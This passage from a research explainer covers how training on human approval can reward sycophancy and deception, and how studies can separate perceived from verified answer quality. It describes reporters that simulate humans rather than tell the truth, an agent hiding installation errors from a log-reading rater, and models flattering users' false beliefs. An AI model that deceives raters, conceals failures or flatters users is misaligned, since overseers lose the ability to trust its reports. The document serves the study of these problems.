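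The translator might also be faster, because it can reuse what the AI has already worked out. It loses this advantage if a person can easily reason through the training questions, since imitating that reasoning is then fast too. Christiano and colleagues found this idea more promising, because well-chosen hard training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

Christiano and colleagues also considered the optimists' point about consistency. Given two nearly identical robberies with obvious tampering in only one, a human simulator would report tampering only in that one, and a person comparing the answers might get suspicious. But a reporter could instead learn to give whatever set of answers looks consistent to the person checking. How hard that is depends mostly on the checker, so it need not get harder as the AI gets more complex. They called this argument far from watertight.

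Later proposals had a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more, for example in response to changes in the AI's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

Honest translation might also be less distinct from simulation than it sounds. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano considered the possibility that the simplest translation relies on observations. The model would generate a video from its own picture of the world, then predict what a person would think had produced it. The translation would lose anything that left no trace in the video.

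Christiano and colleagues rejected a proposal if they could describe any case, however unlikely, in which it failed. Their counterexamples therefore show that telling the truth may not be the simplest strategy, but they don't show that this is usually so. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

Christiano notes in his earlier post that an AI that already has to predict people can reuse the same machinery to predict what they will approve of. This is an extra concern with chatbots because language models learn from human writing, which gives them a great deal of practice at predicting people.

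### An experiment with weak supervisors

An OpenAI paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), tested whether models copy the mistakes of whoever trains them. The researchers trained a large model on a small model's labels, some of which were wrong. They then measured how much of the gap the large model closed between the small model's score and its own score when trained on correct labels. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a score of 70% closes half the gap.

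On standard language tasks, the largest models often closed more than half of the gap. Larger models also copied fewer of the small supervisor model's mistakes than medium-sized models did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This supports the optimists' view, because the task itself seems to have been easier for the models to learn than the supervisor's mistakes.

The results were much worse when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer, with the larger models usually closing only about 10% of the gap. When the supervisor was much weaker, performance often improved at first, then fell before the model had gone through the data once, as it began to pick up the supervisor's errors. These models learned the better strategy first, as the optimists expect, but lost it with further training.

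The researchers reduced the copying by adding a term to the training that rewarded the larger model for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap closed on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

A small model is an imperfect stand-in for a human rater. Its errors may be harder to copy than people's, which are more regular and appear many times in a language model's training text. The experiment also didn't include reinforcement learning, which can push a model much further towards whatever scores well.

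### How approval changes what a model says

The vault problem concerns two strategies that score equally in training. When scores differ, there is an exact formula for how RLHF should change a model's answers, assuming that training works perfectly:

new share = old share × exp(β × r) / Z

Here r is an answer's reward and β is the strength of training. A larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. Z is the average of exp(βr) over the original model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new shares add up to 100%.

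Shapira and colleagues used this formula to prove a theorem about any trait an answer might have, such as agreeing with the user, hedging or being false:

change in the trait's share = Cov(trait, exp(β × r)) / Z

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait have a larger exp(βr) on average than answers without it. The trait becomes more common if the covariance is positive and less common if it is negative. Truthfulness therefore becomes more common only to the extent that truthful answers receive higher rewards than false ones.

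Suppose a model gives correct answers half the time, convincing wrong ones 20% of the time, and says "not sure" otherwise. Raters can't tell the correct answers from the wrong ones and give both a reward of 1, while "not sure" gets 0. With β = 1, the weights of correct and wrong answers are multiplied by 2.72 and the weight of "not sure" by 1. The last two columns show what happens if checking lowers the reward of wrong answers to 0.

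| Answer | Share before training | Reward, no checking | Share after training | Reward, with checking | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1 | 62% | 1 | 73% |
| Convincing but wrong | 20% | 1 | 25% | 0 | 11% |
| "Not sure" | 30% | 0 | 14% | 0 | 16% |

Without checking, accuracy rises from 50% to 62% after training, but wrong answers become more common in the same proportion. When the model commits to an answer, it is right 71% of the time both before and after training, so training has only replaced admissions of doubt with answers of the same quality as before. With checking, the trained model is right 87% of the time when it commits to an answer.

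The example also depends on raters giving the two kinds of answer exactly the same reward. If convincing wrong answers earned 1.01 instead of 1, the shares would hardly change at β = 1. But with no penalty for drifting, always giving convincing wrong answers would earn the most reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more generally that when two options earn nearly the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can completely change which behaviour is best. Xu also proves that adding a reward for varied output makes the change gradual again but reduces the reward earned.

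Xu suggests that a jump of this kind explains why the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment became more persuasive without becoming more correct. This fits the results, but so do other explanations, including the missing stories. Real training also stops well short of the optimum that these theorems describe.

### When raters' bias gets into the reward

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when raters' choices will produce a reward that favours sycophancy. Take a question in which the user states a false belief. The comparisons that matter are those between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If raters choose the agreeing answer with probability P, the log-odds of that choice are:

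log(P / (1 − P))

The average of this number over all such pairs measures the raters' bias. If the average is positive, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement, and a small amount of training will make the model more sycophantic. This result assumes that raters' choices fit the formula used to train the reward model. If they don't fit well, the bias must be large enough to outweigh the error.

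Because the measure averages log-odds, raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without agreement getting a higher average reward. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the average reward is higher for correction.

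The effect of stronger training is less predictable because exp(βr) gives extra weight to the highest scores. A few extremely high-scoring answers that agree with the user can increase sycophancy even if such answers score lower on average.

To measure how often rewards favour agreement in practice, the researchers had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy increased on those questions and fell on the rest, which matches the theory. So these reward models gave truthful answers higher scores on most questions, but on a large minority, more training with them would make the answers worse.

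Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worse when users rate answers to their own questions, as with a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but didn't test it.

### A penalty for agreement

Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

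λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of the others))

The weight of an answer is exp(βr), as before. This penalty is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent that increase, this penalty gives the result closest to that of ordinary training.

In the example without checking, the same calculation works for the convincing wrong answers. Their weight is 2.72 and the average weight of the other answers is 2.07, so λ is 0.27. After training with this penalty, 66% of answers are correct, 20% are wrong and 14% are "not sure". The penalty stops the share of wrong answers from growing but doesn't reduce it, so it stays at exactly 20%.

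To use such a penalty, developers have to know which answers to penalize. Agreement is easier to detect than error, since the user's belief is usually in the question, but developers still have to know that the belief is false. A model might also learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for instance by mentioning only the facts that support the user. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their correction, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

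### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even unbiased raters can give a model misleading feedback, because they don't see everything it did. When a chatbot searches the web, for example, the user sees the answer but not the pages it read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that raters judge sensibly from what they see, and ask what training on their judgements would produce.

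Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the best behaviour. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the model's work by more than they would if it behaved in the best way, so the work looks better to them. In overjustification, the model does worse work to keep raters from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues prove that if no behaviour both is best and looks best to raters, training will lead to at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to raters.

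In one of their examples, an AI agent installs two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the second installation then fails, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had never attempted it. An admitted failure costs the agent 5 points. A hidden one really deserves a loss of 5 + r, where r is how much the rater dislikes concealment. But the rater isn't sure that anything was hidden. If the rater thinks there is a probability p that a silent log conceals a failure, the expected loss is p × (5 + r), so hiding the error pays whenever:

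p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, honesty scores better only when the rater is more than 83% sure of a cover-up. If r is 5, the threshold falls to 50%. If the rater has no particular dislike of concealment, honesty can't score better unless the rater is certain of a cover-up.

A rater can also be too suspicious. Sometimes the second installation is so unlikely to work that the agent shouldn't attempt it. A very suspicious rater scores the agent's silence about it lower than an admitted failure, so the agent learns to attempt the installation anyway to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is overjustification. A chatbot would be doing something similar if it filled an answer with unnecessary steps to prove that it did the work.

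These examples are deliberately simple and use a simulated rater, so they show that an incentive exists but not how often real models respond to it. Lang and colleagues also tried training that accounted for what the rater could see, and this method found the best behaviour in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed. To use it with real people, developers would have to know what each rater believes about the things the rater can't see. Another remedy is to let raters ask the model what happened, but as in the diamond example, this works only if the model answers honestly.

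### What makes truth pay

A model can give a true answer only if it has found one, so ability matters. In the three-answer example, suppose the model starts with 95% correct answers, 2% convincing wrong ones and 3% "not sure". Training without checking then raises the share of wrong answers only from 2.00% to 2.04%. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that sycophancy can't increase much if a model sticks to what it knows regardless of what the user believes.

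If raters prefer a trait strongly enough, training can still make it common in a model that rarely showed it at first. For example, if 1% of a model's answers have a trait that scores 3 points higher than the rest, training at β = 1 raises their share to 17%. A 3-point gap means raters choose such an answer about 95% of the time. More capable models are also better at predicting their raters' choices, which is why Christiano and colleagues worry more about very capable systems than about weak ones.

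Whether ability helps therefore depends on what information the raters have. In the rerun of Wen and colleagues' reading task where the reward model could also read the story, accuracy rose to 72%. Information matters more than suspicion here, because a rater who can look at the evidence marks down false answers, while one who is merely suspicious may mark down honest ones too.

The chance that an error will be discovered later can make up for some of what raters miss, but only if the discovery affects the training signal. Hindsight feedback in the simulated shop penalized false claims, but an error that a user discovers a month later and never reports has no effect on training.

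The effect of checking also depends on whether the model can learn which errors will be caught. Suppose checkers catch half of the wrong answers in the original example and give them −1, while the rest still get 1. If they choose answers to check at random, every wrong answer scores 0 on average, and the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 11%, as in the table. If they always catch the same kinds of error and miss the others, the share falls only to 16%, and the errors they miss rise from 10% of all answers to 14%. A developer who checks only facts that are easy to look up would therefore still be training the model to make convincing mistakes about everything else.

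## How can a study separate perceived from verified quality?

Researchers have to grade the answers independently, then separately record how users react to right and wrong ones. To learn whether fluency or confidence causes those reactions, they also have to vary the style while keeping the content the same. Few studies do all of this, and each common design leaves some questions unanswered.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
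|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison, with independent grading of both answers | Whether people choose the better answer when they don't know its source | Which features of the answers swayed them |
| Planted errors, with style varied separately | Whether style affects how well people tell right from wrong | Whether a model's own errors are as easy to spot as planted ones |
| Quick judgements scored against careful experts | How often people in a hurry accept wrong answers | Whether they would do better with more time |
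| Outcomes after people use the advice | Whether the advice helped | Whether a bad outcome came from the answer or from how people used it |
| Regression of real choices on correctness and style | How closely each goes with approval in ordinary use | Whether either one causes approval |

### Grading the answers

Hiding the source of an answer prevents prejudice for or against AI, but it doesn't show which answer was right. Miroyan and colleagues compared 100 votes from their search arena with the judgements of three experts. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The voters weren't choosing at random, but they and the experts could have agreed because both like long answers. The researchers treat the votes as personal preferences, not verdicts on correctness.

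Graders also make mistakes, and their mistakes distort the results more when a model is usually right. Suppose people accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and graders mislabel 5% of all answers. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, the graders will mark 140 answers wrong, but 45 of those will be right. People will accept about 56% of the 140, well above the true false-positive rate of 40%. For a model that gets half its answers right, the same grading error rate would raise the apparent false-positive rate only to about 43%. Checking every answer marked wrong a second time would remove most of this error.

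Wen and colleagues compared the judgments of people working under a time limit with those of careful experts. In a study like this, the false-positive rate depends partly on the time limit, so it is mainly useful for comparing models judged under the same conditions. Giving some participants more time would show how many of the mistakes came from haste.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose researchers write four versions of each answer, which are either right or wrong and either fluent or plain. Each participant sees one version and says whether they approve of it. These results are invented:

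| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Plain | 71% | 40% | 31 points |
| Gain from fluency | 9 points | 32 points | |

Fluency raises approval of both right and wrong answers, but it helps wrong ones far more. The gap in approval between them shrinks from 31 points to 8, so people become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are right, about 64% of the plain answers that people approve will be right, compared with 53% of the fluent ones.

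Yet people in this example approve of right answers more often than wrong ones within each style. Fluent wrong answers have an approval rate only one point higher than plain right ones, and that is the only comparison here that could support a headline saying users prefer wrong answers.

The researchers need all four versions to see this. If they tested only wrong answers, they would find the 32-point gain but not whether fluency hides errors or just makes people more accepting of every answer. With only fluent answers, they would find that people could barely tell right from wrong, but not whether fluency was the reason.

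Even in plain style, 71% of right answers were approved, so their approval rate had less room to rise. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because fluency multiplied the odds of approval by about 1.6 for right answers and 3.9 for wrong ones.

The study would also need to be fairly large. With 100 independent judgements of each version, the 23-point difference between the two gains would have a margin of error of about 18 points. With 25 judgements of each, the margin would be about 35 points, and the researchers could easily miss the effect.

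Rewriting an answer in a plainer style may drop a warning or make an error more obvious, so someone other than the writer should confirm that the rewrite makes the same claims as the original.

### Planted errors in practice

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *When Should I Trust This?*, although they varied signs of confidence and sources, not fluency. Each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. In the wrong versions, the chatbot recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

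Many of the answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage, that was unrelated to whether the answer was right. People who saw a confidence sign rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. They also rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The confidence sign therefore affected perceived accuracy about as much as actual correctness did, though both effects were small. There was no evidence that it affected ratings of wrong answers more than ratings of right ones.

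The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked them to rate the chatbot again. In the same group, trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. This suggests that most people who had trusted a wrong answer hadn't noticed the error, not that they had noticed and didn't care. The second rating probably exaggerates the change, because starting a question with the statement that the answer was incorrect invites a lower score.

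The experiment had thousands of participants but only three questions, so it gives precise estimates of how people react to those three errors but is much weaker evidence about errors in general. Participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves, and someone whose own snake plant is dying might read the answer more carefully.

### Putting correctness into a regression

Researchers can also look for the pattern in the two-by-two example in existing data. They grade the answers, measure their style, and fit a formula such as:

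log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × right + c × fluent + d × right × fluent

P is the probability of approval, and "right" and "fluent" are each 1 or 0. The invented results give a = −0.41, b = 1.30, c = 1.35 and d = −0.86. The important number is d, which is negative because correctness makes less difference to approval when an answer is fluent. A formula without that term would give fluency the same weight for all answers and would not show this difference.

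Leaderboards rarely have the grades needed to separate perceived from verified quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a site backed by the French government that works like Chatbot Arena. It estimates which aspects of presentation are associated with winning after controlling for the others. Like style control on other leaderboards, this method can't separate a bias towards longer answers from a preference for better content. The study also compares the adjusted rankings with outside leaderboards to see whether the adjustment brings them closer to independent measures of ability.

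Grading a random sample of the answers would help more, but the result would still be only a correlation. Stronger models may write more fluently and make fewer mistakes, and a regression can't fully separate fluency from accuracy if they nearly always occur together. It also can't account for unmeasured features.

### Why a better model can look more misleading

The false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that users accept, can rise because a model has improved. Suppose an old model makes 40 errors in 100 answers. 20 are obvious, and users accept 20% of those. The other 20 are subtle, and users accept 70%. A new model makes no obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and users still accept 70% of the subtle ones. The false-positive rate rises from 45% to 70%, although the number of wrong answers users accept falls from 18 to 7.

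| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 20, of which users accept 4 | 0 |
| Subtle errors | 20, of which users accept 14 | 10, of which users accept 7 |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 18 | 7 |

Users of the new model would accept fewer than half as many wrong answers, even though its false-positive rate is higher. Comparing only the false-positive rates would make the new model seem much more misleading than the old one. The higher rate does matter to a user who already knows for some other reason that an answer is wrong, but this is unusual.

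Comparing the models only on questions that both got wrong reduces this problem. If the new model's ten errors are on questions where the old model also made subtle errors, the rate on those questions is 70% for both models, and the apparent change disappears. Wen and colleagues made this comparison, and accuracy hardly changed in their experiment, so selection probably explains little of their result.

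The comparison doesn't completely remove the problem, because two models can get the same question wrong in different ways. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, one might say 1959, before it was built, and the other 1990, a year too late. More people would accept 1990, but only because it is closer to the truth. Researchers could avoid this by having both models argue for the same wrong answer. That would show which model defends a falsehood better, but not how often it would do so without being told to.

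### The same assistants measured three ways

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured accuracy, approval and results for each of four assistants. All four ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their hidden instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions.

In the main accuracy test, each assistant answered a factual question, and then a user who supported a wrong or alternative answer repeatedly challenged it. The table shows how many answers were right after these challenges, along with scores on neutral exam-style questions. The last column comes from a separate study in which 198 people wrote two emails and revised them using an assistant's feedback. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5, with no indication of which assistant had helped.

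| Assistant | Right after pressure | Right on neutral questions | Average improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 53% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 54% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 54% | 0.24 |

Another 200 people each talked with one of the assistants about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first assistant and 4.41 for the baseline. People also found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful than the other three, and trusted it less than the baseline.

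The finished emails showed no detectable difference in quality. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the difference between the accuracy-first assistant and the baseline was probably between −0.13 and 0.18 points, so a large effect is unlikely. However, the emails were simple, and harder writing tasks might have shown a larger difference.

Naveed and Fain measured approval and accuracy on different tasks, so their results don't show that people preferred wrong answers. Whether a four-day week should be standard is a matter of opinion, and the raters never saw the assistants defend or abandon a factual answer. The accuracy-first assistant was also instructed to correct people directly and skip unnecessary praise, so participants may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

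The baseline and the strongly sycophantic assistant differed by 51 points in accuracy under pressure, but their ratings didn't differ detectably, perhaps because the baseline already agreed with people so often. A developer who tested both in conversations like these and looked only at ratings would not have learned that one of them gave up nearly every correct answer when challenged.

Researchers could test this more directly by asking people about a fact they are likely to have wrong, letting them argue with one of the assistants, and having them rate that assistant before and after they learn the right answer.

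### Developers who felt faster

Measuring outcomes can show that people are wrong about how much an AI helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For almost every task, the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use, with equal odds.

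The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. After the trial, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But a programmer completes a task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that using AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster.

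The programmers in the trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now outdated. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025. METR estimated that AI now cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both results could be due to chance.

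Both figures are also probably too low, because another kind of selection left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

METR's November 2026 pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided this by giving everyone AI and the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This shows how much more the newer model helped than the older one, but not how much either helped compared with no AI.

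Programmers who say today that AI makes them faster are therefore probably right, but they may still overestimate by how much. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the value of their work with AI were only 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI, depending on the question's wording. Both answers can be sincere, because people also use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR looked closely at seven people who reported some of the largest gains in value, and concluded that the two whose public work it could see had overstated their gains.

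People can misjudge AI's help even when it is real. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes an experiment in which people with AI scored higher than people without it but still overestimated their scores, even when paid for accuracy. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites a study at one company with the opposite error, where programmers underestimated how much GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had helped them. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) finds that perceived gains are more consistently positive than objective ones across the research on coding assistants, and recommends that studies state which kind they report.

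### What a study should report

To support a claim that users prefer wrong answers, a study should report at least:

- how the researchers decided which answers were right, and how often their graders disagreed
- how many answers were right and how many were wrong, with approval for each group
- how often people chose a wrong answer when they could have chosen a right one of similar length and style
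- how many different questions the study used, as well as how many people
- how much time people had, whether they could check the answers, and what a mistake would cost them

The number of wrong answers matters because when most answers are wrong, as in the programming study by Kabir and colleagues, people choosing at random will also choose mostly wrong ones. A study that claims a newer model misleads people more should also report how many wrong answers people accepted per 100 answers, and compare the models on questions that both got wrong.

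A study could tell participants the right answers at the end and ask them to choose again. Those who switch probably missed the error the first time, while those who still choose the wrong answer may value something else about it. Without a comparison between similar answers, a study can show that people accept wrong answers, but not that they prefer them.
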